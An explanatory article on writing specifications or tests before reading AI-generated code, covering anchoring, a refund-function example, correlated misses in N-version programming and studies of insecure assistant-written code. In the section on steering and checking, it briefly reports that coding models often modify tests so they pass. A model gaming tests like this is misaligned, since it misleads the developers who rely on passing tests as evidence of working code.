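# Writing specifications and tests before viewing AI-generated code

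## What it means to write specifications or tests before reading generated code

Writing specifications or tests before viewing AI-generated code is a way of reviewing software. A developer asks an AI coding assistant for code, writes down what the code should do, and only then reads it. The aim is to keep the code from influencing the developer's judgment. The written expectation can be a prose specification, a list of inputs with their correct outputs, or a set of tests that a computer can run.

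Practitioners and researchers both recommend some form of this practice. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) advises scientists to state expected inputs and outputs, edge cases and failure modes before they request an implementation. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 22 developers on how to avoid errors of judgment when working with language models. Some suggested deriving tests from the requirements first, and others suggested trying the problem alone before consulting the model. Programmers already used test-driven development for their own code, in which they write a failing test, write code that passes it and then tidy the code.

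### AI coding assistants and code review

An AI coding assistant is a language model that writes code on request. It may complete a line in the developer's editor, answer in a chat, or work as an agent that edits files and runs commands. *What is agentic engineering?* (Willison) describes a coding agent as software that calls a model in a loop, letting the model write and run code until it reaches a goal. According to *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026), the assistants of 2021 mostly suggested single lines or small blocks, and the developer reviewed each one before accepting it. An agent can write a whole feature without anyone watching.

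Generated code usually looks right, so it is hard to judge by eye. Lahiri gives the example request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A typical model writes a tidy one-line function for the first meaning. A user who intended the second gets code that runs without errors but returns the wrong list.

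In ordinary code review, one or more people other than the author examine a program's source code or a change to it, and might notice problems. When a model writes the code, the developer who requested it often becomes the reviewer, and Zhou and colleagues describe programming as moving from producing solutions to evaluating them. Some developers skip this review altogether, and Willison reserves the term "vibe coding" for that case.

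### Specifications, tests and test oracles

A specification is a statement of what a program must and must not do, in ordinary language or in a formal notation. Here is a small one, for the function that calculates refunds in a shop:

> A customer who returns an item on or before day 30 receives the full price. From day 31 through day 60, the customer receives half the price, rounded down to a whole cent. After day 60, the customer receives nothing.

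*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, counts a text as a specification only if it describes the intended behaviour explicitly, so that someone can inspect it. The refund rule meets this definition, but the instruction "write assertions for this method" does not, because it doesn't describe what the method should do. People who work with agents often use the word more narrowly. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) defines a "spec" as a structured natural-language document that expresses what the software does and guides an AI coding agent. That definition assumes a model will read the document, whereas the refund rule is a specification even if no model reads it.

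A test is a runnable check that gives the program an input and compares what it does with an expected result. Mughal and Bilal divide a test into four parts: an input, the program, the program's output, and the test oracle, which is whatever supplies the expected result, such as a person, a specification or another program. In a test of the refund function, the input might be a price of 1001 cents and a return on day 30. The output is the amount the function returns, and the oracle is the rule, which gives an expected result of 1001 cents. For many real programs, nobody knows the right answer in advance, which software engineers call the oracle problem.

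Even with a good oracle, tests cover only finitely many inputs, as Lahiri points out, so a program that passes all of them can still fail on another input. A failing test is also weak evidence on its own, because the test itself may be wrong. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) therefore uses a stricter measure, fault detection, which requires a test to fail on the faulty program and pass on a correct one. A refund test with an expected result of 900 cents for day 30 would fail on nearly any program, including a correct one, so it would not count as detecting a fault.

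### Independent-first judgment and anchoring

Independent-first judgment means forming and recording one's own judgment before seeing someone else's answer. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes one such design, called "update", in which people decide without the AI's recommendation, then see it and may change their minds. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a similar step for accountants, but leaves open whether it reduces harmful reliance on the model or entrenches the person's own mistake.

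Anchoring is when an answer someone has already seen pulls their later judgment toward it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured it among pathologists who first made an estimate alone and later made a final one while seeing an AI's estimate. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the pathologists' own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. Anchoring appeared whether the AI's suggestion would have improved or worsened the pathologist's estimate.

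### The procedure

The order of the steps matters more than the tools. A reviewer can follow the steps with a sheet of paper or a full set of automated tests.

1. Read the request only. Leave the code closed, along with any summary of it that the assistant has written.
2. List the expected outputs, the boundary cases and the forbidden behaviour. A boundary case is an input at the edge where a rule changes.
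3. Fix the list in writing, for example as a dated note or as a test file saved in the project's version history.
4. Obtain the code, or open it if it already exists.
5. Run the tests.
6. Read the code against the list, including the items that no test covers.
7. Settle each mismatch by deciding whether the code or the expectation is wrong.

Under the refund rule, the amount changes after day 30 and again after day 60, so the reviewer chooses days 30, 31, 60 and 61 as test cases. The reviewer picks a price of 1001 cents because halving an odd number shows whether the program rounds down. The expected refunds are then 1001 cents on day 30, 500 on days 31 and 60, and 0 on day 61. The reviewer also writes, under forbidden behaviour, that a refund must never exceed the price and that calculating a refund must not alter the customer's order. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) similarly recommends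 basing tests of generated code on business acceptance criteria, boundary cases and error cases.

If the reviewer turns the list into runnable tests, it helps to run them once before any real code exists. Willison explains in *Red/green TDD* that a test that passes at that stage is not exercising the new code. An empty refund function should fail all four tests.

The assistant's code then arrives:

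```python
def refund(price_cents, day):
    if day < 30:
        return price_cents
    if day <= 60:
        return price_cents // 2
    return 0
```

The double slash divides and rounds down. The results for a price of 1001 cents are as follows.

| Day of return | Reviewer's expectation | Code returns | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1001 | 500 | fails |
| 31 | 500 | 500 | passes |
| 60 | 500 | 500 | passes |
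| 61 | 0 | 0 | passes |

Only day 30 fails. The first comparison gives the full refund for fewer than 30 days, but the rule includes day 30. A reviewer who had chosen days 10, 45 and 90 would have seen all three pass, so writing the list first does not help if the list misses the boundary. Reading the code against the remaining items reveals no other failures. For any ordinary price, the refund never exceeds the price, and the function does not change the order.

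The mismatch on day 30 is easy to settle because the rule contains the words "up to and including". The code is wrong, and changing `<` to `<=` fixes it. A mismatch can also come from an error in the reviewer's list. If the reviewer had carelessly rounded up and recorded 501 for day 31, the test would fail on correct code. The reviewer would then check the rule, find the words "rounded down", and correct the list.

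Sometimes the request does not settle what the code should do. The refund rule, for example, leaves open whether day 1 is the day of purchase or the day of delivery. If the reviewer assumed one and the program that calls the function was written for the other, neither the list nor the code shows which is right, so someone at the shop has to decide. More generally, Lahiri notes that only the user can confirm that a specification is right. Users and engineers may also disagree among themselves. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) acknowledges this but assumes agreement in its definitions.

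A reviewer who changes an expectation after seeing the code should be able to point to the words in the request, or to the person, that justify the change. If the only reason is that the code does something else, the reviewer is using the code as the standard for its own correctness.

### A test copied from the code

Now suppose the reviewer reads the refund function before writing any tests. The reviewer finds it reasonable, runs it on a few day values near the boundaries, and saves the results as tests. The function returns 500 for day 30, so the saved test has 500 as its expected result. All the tests pass. When a colleague later corrects the comparison, the day-30 test fails, and the colleague has to work out why a correct program breaks the tests. By Konstantinou and colleagues' measure, this test is the reverse of a useful one because it passes on the faulty program and fails on the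 correct one.

Mughal and Bilal call an oracle of this kind implementation-derived. It accepts what the code currently does, so it catches later changes but misses a bug that is already there. Such tests are useful, for example, when a team wants to reorganise old code without altering its behaviour, but they cannot show that new code is right. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that in AI-assisted review in general, a specification supplies a reference from outside the model, and that without one "review checks code against itself".

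Language models make the same mistake when they write tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a faulty text-comparison function that used a plain equality check where the correct version used a different comparison. A model given the faulty version treated its behaviour as intended and wrote a test that asserted it.

### Four choices that separate versions of the practice

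Developers use names such as "test-first" and "spec-first" for workflows that have little in common beyond putting a specification or test before the code. These workflows differ mainly in whether a person or a model writes the specification or test, whether the person writes it or approves a draft, whether the model that writes the code sees it, and whether whoever wrote it has already seen the code.

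A person who writes a test has to work out the expected result, such as that 1001 cents on day 30 means a refund of 1001 cents. Models can draft tests much faster, and in many workflows the person is left to approve them. *Claude Code*, Anthropic's post about its coding agent, recommends asking the model to write tests from expected pairs of inputs and outputs, confirming that the tests fail, and saving them once the developer is satisfied. The model is then told to write code until the tests pass, without changing them.

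Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a more elaborate version named TiCoder. A model generates several candidate programs and several candidate tests from the same request. TiCoder runs every test on every program and looks for the test that best divides the programs. If $G^+$ is the set of programs that pass a test and $G^-$ the set that fail it, the score of the test is

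$$\frac{\min(|G^+|,\,|G^-|)}{\max(|G^+|,\,|G^-|)}$$

If six of ten candidate refund programs return 1001 on day 30 and the other four return 500, a test of day 30 scores 4/6, or about 0.67. A test of day 10, on which all ten agree, scores 0. TiCoder shows the developer the highest-scoring test, and the developer indicates whether it matches their intention by answering yes, no or undefined. In one variant, the developer can also supply the correct output. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answer and shows code only after the questions are over.

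Approving a draft test takes less work than writing one, but it means judging an answer that has already been proposed. If the draft gives 500 as the result for day 30, that number can anchor the developer before any code appears. The TiCoder variant that asks for the correct output requires more of the developer at this step. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) concludes that a person still has to validate the expected results even when the model works from a description of the intended behaviour.

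Workflows also differ in what the code-writing model receives. In specification-driven development, the developer gives the model a specification, written before the code, as its instructions. A reviewer can also give the model only the bare request and keep the list of requirements private. A held-back test is one that the model writing the code cannot see.

Seeing the code first biases the tests that a person or a model then writes. Konstantinou and colleagues explain that a model produces text piece by piece, with each piece conditioned on what came before, so faulty code earlier in a conversation influences the tests that follow. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) finds that buggy code in the prompt shifts a model's preferences towards tests that assert the buggy behaviour. Its remedy is to have the model describe the intended behaviour first, then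 replace the code in the prompt with that description. *Best practices*, Anthropic's documentation for its agent, suggests using one session to write the tests and another to write the code that passes them. This keeps the code out of the session that writes the tests, though the model may still misread the same sentence of the request in both sessions.

The versions described so far compare as follows.

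| Version | Who drafts the expectation | The person's part | Does the code-writing model see it? | Had the drafter seen the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private refund list | Person | Writes it | No | No |
| Tests, then code (Anthropic) | Model, from the person's examples | Approves it | Yes | No |
| TiCoder (Fakhoury and colleagues) | Model | Approves, rejects or corrects it | No, the tests filter finished programs | No |
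| Specification-driven development (Böckeler) | Person or model | Writes or reviews it | Yes | Usually not |
| Tests requested after the code, in the same conversation (Konstantinou and colleagues) | Model | May review it | Only after writing the code | Yes |

### The steering effect and the checking effect

Writing specifications or tests before reading generated code can improve software in two ways. Giving them to the model may change the code it writes (the steering effect). A reviewer who sets expectations before reading may also find different defects in the same code (the checking effect).

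In the refund example, suppose the developer gives the assistant the four expected amounts along with the rule. The assistant may well write `<=` in the first comparison, leaving no defect to find. Now suppose the developer keeps the list private and the assistant writes `<`. The day-30 test fails, and the developer corrects the code. The shop ends up with the same correct function both times, but in the first case the list changed what the model wrote and the developer's reading contributed nothing, while in the second the list exposed the defect during review.

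To measure either effect alone, researchers have to hold the other constant. For the steering effect, they can give the model the expectations in one condition, withhold them in another, and grade the code before anyone reviews it. For the checking effect, they can give every reviewer the same faulty code, have half of them write expectations first, and count the defects each half finds. TiCoder combines the two effects, because the approved tests remove faulty programs and the developer has also thought about the behaviour before reading any code, so a better result could come from either.

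Giving the expectations to the model also makes a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct. A program that contained only the four recorded answers for 1001 cents would pass all four refund tests and fail for every other price. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* also warns that models will often modify the tests so that they pass. Anthropic's post suggests asking independent agents to check whether the code fits the tests too closely. A developer who wants the expectations both to guide the model and to check its code can give the assistant the rule and the amounts for 1001 cents, and hold back a test with a price of 1999 cents on day 30, for which the only correct refund is 1999.

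## Why the order could matter, and when it would not

The argument for writing expectations first is that it makes tests better at checking the code. Tests written after reading the code may copy its errors, as the saved refund test did, but expected results written beforehand cannot.

### The premises

The argument rests on five premises.

1. Anchoring: reading plausible code pulls the reader's idea of correct behaviour toward what the code does.
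2. Copying: that pull reaches the tests, so tests written afterwards miss many of the defects that the reader has already missed.
3. Isolation: the person who writes first has not seen the code, or a summary of it.
4. Strength: expectations written without the code catch nearly as many defects as expectations written with it in view.
5. Persistence: once the code is open, the person keeps to the written expectation unless the request gives a reason to change it.

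Isolation is the easiest to achieve, because a person only has to write the specification and tests before opening the generated code. This prevents them from copying the model's mistakes, but they can still make the same mistakes without seeing the code.

Tests written before viewing the code may be weaker, because code contains useful hints. Someone who sees a special branch for empty lists will think of testing an empty list, while someone working from the request alone may not. Whether writing first is still worthwhile depends on how much harm copying from the code does.

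### How shared misses weaken a second check

When a reviewer both reads the code and runs tests, a defect escapes only if both checks miss it. Let $a$ be the share of defects that reading misses and $b$ the share that the tests miss. The share that escapes both is

$$ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and positive when they tend to fall on the same defects.

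The formula comes from the definition of correlation. Each defect gets one mark for reading and one for the tests, and each mark is 1 if that check misses the defect and 0 otherwise. The average product of the two marks is the share of defects that both checks miss. It equals $ab$ plus the covariance of the marks, which is $r$ times the product of their standard deviations, $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$ and $\sqrt{b(1-b)}$.

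The values below are illustrative. In each row, reading misses half of all defects.

| Tests | Tests miss ($b$) | Correlation ($r$) | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses unrelated to those of reading | 60% | 0 | 30% |
| Misses correlated with those of reading | 60% | 0.5 | 42% |
| Weaker tests, misses unrelated | 70% | 0 | 35% |
| Weaker tests, misses still correlated | 70% | 0.5 | 46% |

In the first two rows, the tests on their own catch 40 of every 100 defects. At a correlation of 0.5, reading also caught most of those 40, so the tests catch about 8 of the 50 defects that reading missed, compared with 20 when the misses are unrelated.

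Suppose that tests written after reading have a correlation of 0.5, and that writing them first removes the correlation but makes them weaker. Moving from the second row to the third then lowers the share of escaped defects from 42% to 35%. The two approaches break even when $0.5b = 0.4225$, or $b \approx 0.845$, so tests written first would only have to catch about 16% of defects to match correlated tests that catch 40%.

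The fourth row shows the opposite result. If writing first weakens the tests without changing the correlation, more defects escape. When the tests miss 70% of defects, writing first reduces escaped defects only if it lowers the correlation below about 0.32.

### Why separate work does not guarantee independence

Two people working separately can still miss the same things, because some things are hard for everyone. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this mathematically for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote among the outputs decides the result. Engineers had hoped that separately written programs would fail independently, so that two would rarely fail together.

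The model gives each input $x$ a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the proportion of all programmers whose program would fail on it. Let $Q$ describe how often each input occurs in use. A randomly chosen program fails with probability $\int \theta\,dQ$, and two randomly chosen programs both fail with probability $\int \theta^2\,dQ$. The gap between the second figure and what independence predicts is

$$\int \theta^2\,dQ - \left(\int \theta\,dQ\right)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

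which is the variance of the difficulty. It is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee stress that choosing the programmers independently does not make their programs fail independently.

The same algebra works for two checkers who look for defects. Suppose each checker misses half of the defects with probability 0.2 and the other half with probability 0.8. Each misses 50% overall, so independence would predict that both miss 25%. The actual figure is

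$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8)^2 = 0.34$$

The extra 9 points are the variance of the difficulty. They correspond to a correlation of 0.36, although neither checker copied anything.

Writing the specification and tests first can remove the correlation that comes from copying, but not the correlation that comes from difficulty. If the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.36 and the tests stay as strong as before, the share of defects that escape falls from 42% to 39%. If the tests also weaken, so that they miss 70% of defects, the share rises to 43%, and the reviewer would have done slightly better by reading the code first.

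Two checks can also miss different kinds of defects. If reading misses one kind with probability 0.8 and tests miss it with probability 0.2, and the probabilities are reversed for the other kind, only 16% of defects get past both checks. Reading code and running tests are different activities, so they may catch somewhat different defects whether the tests are written before or after viewing the code.

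#### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the best-known test of independence, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write the same program from one specification without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

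Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random test cases and compared their outputs with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and every program was right on more than 99% of the cases. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, and on two of those cases eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced roughly 130 cases with two or more failures. The test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence.

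About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different answers in borderline cases at limited precision. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. These errors came from misunderstandings and missed cases, and a person with the same gap would probably leave the case out of their tests too. In a questionnaire, the students also gave similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest, as the idea of varying difficulty would predict.

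An earlier experiment had already exposed ambiguities in the specification, and Knight and Leveson judged that none of the common faults came from ambiguity or omission in it. They suggested that testing may remove one-off mistakes more easily than common ones. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* later modelled a related trade-off, in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may make the programs less diverse.

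The experiment used one small problem, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to others. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

#### Repeating the test with language models

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Changing the agent or the programming language did not eliminate the shared failures.

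Most of the failing programs shared one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity about which of two equivalent angles to compare. The students of the 1980s had also shared mistakes in geometry. Neither experiment measured how often a person and a model fail on the same case, but the resemblance is a reason not to assume that a reviewer's blind spots differ from the model's.

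A second opinion can still help when errors are correlated. When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and combined the solutions by vote. Groups of five raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent errors would have allowed. When all the solutions in a group came from the same model, the share fell below 30%. The problems came from programming contests and had precise specifications, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain much of the overlap in errors.

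### Deciding before seeing an AI's advice

Experiments outside programming provide evidence about anchoring and persistence by testing whether people resist a wrong answer better if they have to think before they see it. Psychologists call this kind of requirement a cognitive forcing function, which is a step that interrupts quick judgment at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause.

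Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI's advice identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its suggestion and an explanation at once, sometimes with a statement of the AI's confidence. The forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision first and then revise it if they wished. Each participant worked with two of the designs, assigned at random.

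| Measure | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers on questions the AI got wrong, without reducing overall accuracy. But people did much better on those questions when they had not seen the AI's advice. With the forcing designs, almost half of the answers to those questions still followed the wrong suggestion.

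The experiment only indirectly supports deciding first. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit may come from slowing people down, whether or not they record an answer. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they first decided unaided, before seeing the AI's recommendation.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also liked them slightly less, though that difference was not statistically significant. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. Among participants who enjoy mental effort, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers on questions the AI got wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.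 A team that makes everyone write expectations first may therefore see a smaller average benefit than its members who enjoy mental effort do.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, studied written answers, a task somewhat closer to judging a program than picking an ingredient from a list is. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer questions about staff benefits and travel rules from a reference document, with a language model's draft to help. Each person did eight tasks, and in four of them the draft contained false statements. In half of the tasks, one group had to write their own answer before seeing the draft. Of the other two groups, one was given highlighted passages and the other had to read the document first.

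False drafts lowered the quality of the final answers from 5.77 to 4.34 on the researchers' scale, and none of the three aids significantly reduced that damage. With about eleven people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it does not show that writing first is useless. The changes participants made to their own answers are more informative. Some added the model's false text to a correct answer, so their final reply contradicted itself. One participant first wrote that they did not have the information, then saw the draft and submitted its false claim.

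A person can form an independent judgment and give it up a minute later. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists revised estimates they had already made after seeing the AI's number. A runnable test should hold up better than a remembered opinion, because a failing test keeps failing until someone changes the code or the test. But a reviewer who sees the failure can still find the code convincing and change the test's expected result.

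Participants in the text experiment also complained of the extra work, and one remarked that editing someone else's answer is easier than starting from nothing. Having to write first in some tasks may have made people more likely to use the model's draft in others. When the draft appeared at once, people who sometimes had to write first used it in 61% of cases, compared with 42% in the group with highlighting. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people were saving themselves effort after the harder tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.09$).

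### Confirmation bias among software testers

Anchoring affects what a tester takes to be the right answer. Confirmation bias, the related tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, affects which cases the tester tries.

The classic demonstration is an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants had to discover a hidden rule about triples of numbers by proposing triples and hearing whether each one fitted. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which repeats the task with language models, reports that the human participants whose first guess at the rule was right had tried, on average, 1.79 triples that contradicted their idea for every one that agreed with it. Those whose first guess was wrong had mostly tried triples that agreed with their idea, with an average of 0.24 contradicting triples for every agreeing one.

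Software testers show the same habit. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of research, reports that testers tend to design and run more tests that confirm a program's expected behaviour than tests that could reveal a failure. It also cites studies that link confirmation bias in testing to more defects in released software. This research concerns testing in general and did not compare people who wrote tests before seeing the code with people who wrote them after.

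Testing a case that should work is not always a sign of bias. Trying an ordinary purchase is the quickest way to discover that a shop's software rejects ordinary purchases. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) distinguishes this "positive test strategy", which people apply to an idea they are still testing, from confirmation bias, which protects a belief they already hold. A reviewer who has just read a convincing function is at risk of confirmation bias, because they may already believe the function works and think only of inputs it visibly handles.

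Writing first keeps the code from shaping the reviewer's belief about what the request means, but the reviewer still has such a belief. By habit, the reviewer will list cases that fit it and few that might contradict it, like a refund tester who tries only days in the middle of each period. The same review of biases describes two remedies that have some evidence. Several studies found that delaying the final judgment and working more slowly reduced confirmation bias. In another, instructions to look for evidence both for and against a claim reduced a closely related bias from 50% to 27.5%. Requiring the list to include forbidden behaviour is a similar instruction, and a reviewer can follow it before or after reading the code.

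### Where writing first would not help

Some defects go unnoticed whether the reviewer writes tests before or after seeing the code. Suppose a sales manager asks for a program that emails every customer who ordered last week. The model writes code that selects orders from the past seven days. The reviewer also takes "last week" to mean the past seven days and writes tests accordingly, but the manager meant the previous Monday to Sunday. The tests pass, the code reads well and the wrong customers get the email. If the reviewer had taken the phrase to mean Monday to Sunday, a test would have failed and someone would have asked the manager. Writing specifications or tests first exposes an ambiguous request only when the reviewer's interpretation differs from the one in the code. Tests written by the model that wrote the code can contain the same misreading.

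A list also cannot catch a problem that nobody thought to put on it. The email program might write every customer's address to a log that the whole company can read. Few reviewers would list that in advance, so only reading the code is likely to reveal it. Reading less carefully once the tests have passed is therefore risky. The weaker but unrelated tests from the table miss 70% of defects. If passing them reassures the reviewer so much that he or she misses 60% of defects when reading instead of 50%, the share that escapes both checks rises from 35% to 42%, which removes nearly all of the benefit.

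The formula counts missed defects but ignores false alarms. A reviewer's own mistakes in the list do less harm than errors copied from the code, because they usually make a test fail and get noticed. But they still take time to resolve, and a stubborn reviewer may change correct code to match the list. As models improve, these mistakes account for a larger share of the mismatches. If the code is wrong on 5 of 100 listed cases and the list is wrong on 10 others, two thirds of the mismatches are the reviewer's errors.

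The order matters little when the expected results come from somewhere other than the reviewer's judgment. A developer who tests a payroll program against the tax authority's published tables will find the same figures before and after reading the code. Reading the code first could still influence which salaries the developer looks up.

Whether to write the tests first also depends on how much longer it takes. Suppose an average change to a program contains 0.2 defects, and writing the tests first takes ten minutes longer than writing them afterwards. Lowering the share of defects that escape from 42% to 35% would then prevent about one escaped defect in every 69 changes, and those changes would take eleven and a half more hours in total. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing a billing error, but too much for a script that someone will run once and whose output they can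 check by eye.

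## Experiments on how often developers accept insecure or wrong code

The argument for writing expectations first assumes that developers let defects through when they read plausible code. To measure how often this happens, researchers have given developers an AI coding assistant and a programming task, then graded the code they handed in. Most of these experiments are about security. Security holes are easy to miss because the program usually works normally until someone attacks it. The control group of the TiCoder study, covered in the next section, judged code that was wrong rather than insecure.

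Accepting bad code, trusting it too much, and failing to notice a defect are different things. A developer who is short of time may notice a vulnerability and leave it in. Another may distrust the assistant and still overlook its mistake.

### Security with and without an assistant

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people five short programming tasks that are easy to solve insecurely. About two thirds were undergraduates, and the rest were graduate students and professional programmers. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to work with an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without one. Everyone had two hours and could search the web.

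| Task | Language | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message digitally | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | C | 21% | 14% |

These figures include some answers that were secure but did not fully work. Access to the assistant lowered security without improving function. In the encryption task, 67% of people with the assistant wrote a correct program, compared with 79% of those without it.

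The gaps are wide, but the comparison group is so small that each person accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for security training, student status and years of programming, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer. The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the confidence interval ran from a reduction of almost three quarters to no reduction. When they analyzed each task separately and corrected for multiple comparisons, the effect was not significant for any of the five.

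The database result needs particular caution because the paper gives two different figures for the comparison group. The main risk in this task is SQL injection, where an attacker types text into a form and the database runs it as a command. Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the comparison group left their code open to this attack, a significant difference, but their results table puts the comparison group at 21%. That is three people instead of one, and with three the difference could easily be due to chance.

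In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller reduction in security. They asked 58 students to write eleven functions for a shopping-list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Half the students received suggestions from a less powerful version of Codex as they typed. Three of the researchers read every submission together, without knowing which group it came from, and marked the weaknesses. They counted a weakness as severe if it appeared on a published list of the 25 most dangerous kinds.

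The assisted group had fewer severe weaknesses per line of code on average. Sandoval and colleagues also tested whether its rate could be more than 10% above the other group's. They could rule this out for functions that compiled ($p = 0.04$), but narrowly failed to do so for functions that also passed a basic set of tests ($p = 0.06$). Per function that compiled, however, the assisted group had slightly more severe weaknesses, 2.21 compared with 2.09 in the other group.

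#### Why the two results differ

| | Perry and colleagues | Sandoval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 47, mostly students | 58, nearly all students |
| Work | Five separate security tasks in three languages | Eleven related functions in C |
| Time | Two hours | Two weeks |
| Form of help | Answers in a separate window | Short completions in the editor |
| Tests | Participants wrote their own, if any | Researchers supplied a basic set |
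| Main measure | Share of answers without security mistakes | Severe weaknesses per line |

The kind of mistake probably matters most. In the encryption and signing tasks, security depended largely on choosing a safe library and safe settings. The assistant often suggested poor ones, and Perry and colleagues suspect that people with the assistant searched the web less. In the C program, the typical mistakes were forgetting to check for an empty pointer and writing past the end of a block of memory, and both groups made them constantly. Perry's own C task fits this explanation, since it was the only one of the five where the assisted group did not have a lower share of secure answers.

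The students in *Lost at C* also wrote more of the code themselves. Their assistant proposed at most 64 tokens at a time, or roughly 250 characters, and they typed about 60% of the final code. Suggestions, including those the students edited, made up 34% of the code and contained 36% of the weaknesses, so they were about as faulty as the rest.

The suggestions may still have influenced the students. Sandoval and colleagues traced one memory error through the records of the 24 assisted students who made it. For 17 of them, the error appeared in a suggestion before it appeared in their file. When a student wrote the error first, the assistant usually suggested it again elsewhere. If unassisted students make similar mistakes on their own, the average difference between the groups can be modest even though some assisted students took their mistakes from the assistant.

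The measures also differ. An answer with one security mistake and an answer with five both fail Perry's test. A count per line distinguishes between them, but the same number of mistakes gives a lower count in a longer program. Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, describe the findings in this area as fragmented and note that they vary with study design. Perry's and Sandoval's results may not conflict, since Perry's estimate is compatible with a small effect and Sandoval's result covers one kind of program. Both studies used versions of Codex that OpenAI replaced long ago.

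#### A newer comparison with professional programmers

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, made a similar comparison with 44 freelance developers. Each developer did two security tasks in Java, one with GitHub Copilot and one without AI. The tasks were to open an encrypted connection to a server and to let a desktop program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission. The researchers varied which task came first and which one allowed Copilot, and told the developers in advance that security would be assessed.

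Nobody wrote a fully secure program, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, all 44 people left out the check that a certificate belongs to the server, which lets an attacker pose as the server. Of the 22 people with Copilot, 18 used an outdated security protocol or did not specify one, compared with 19 of the 22 without Copilot.

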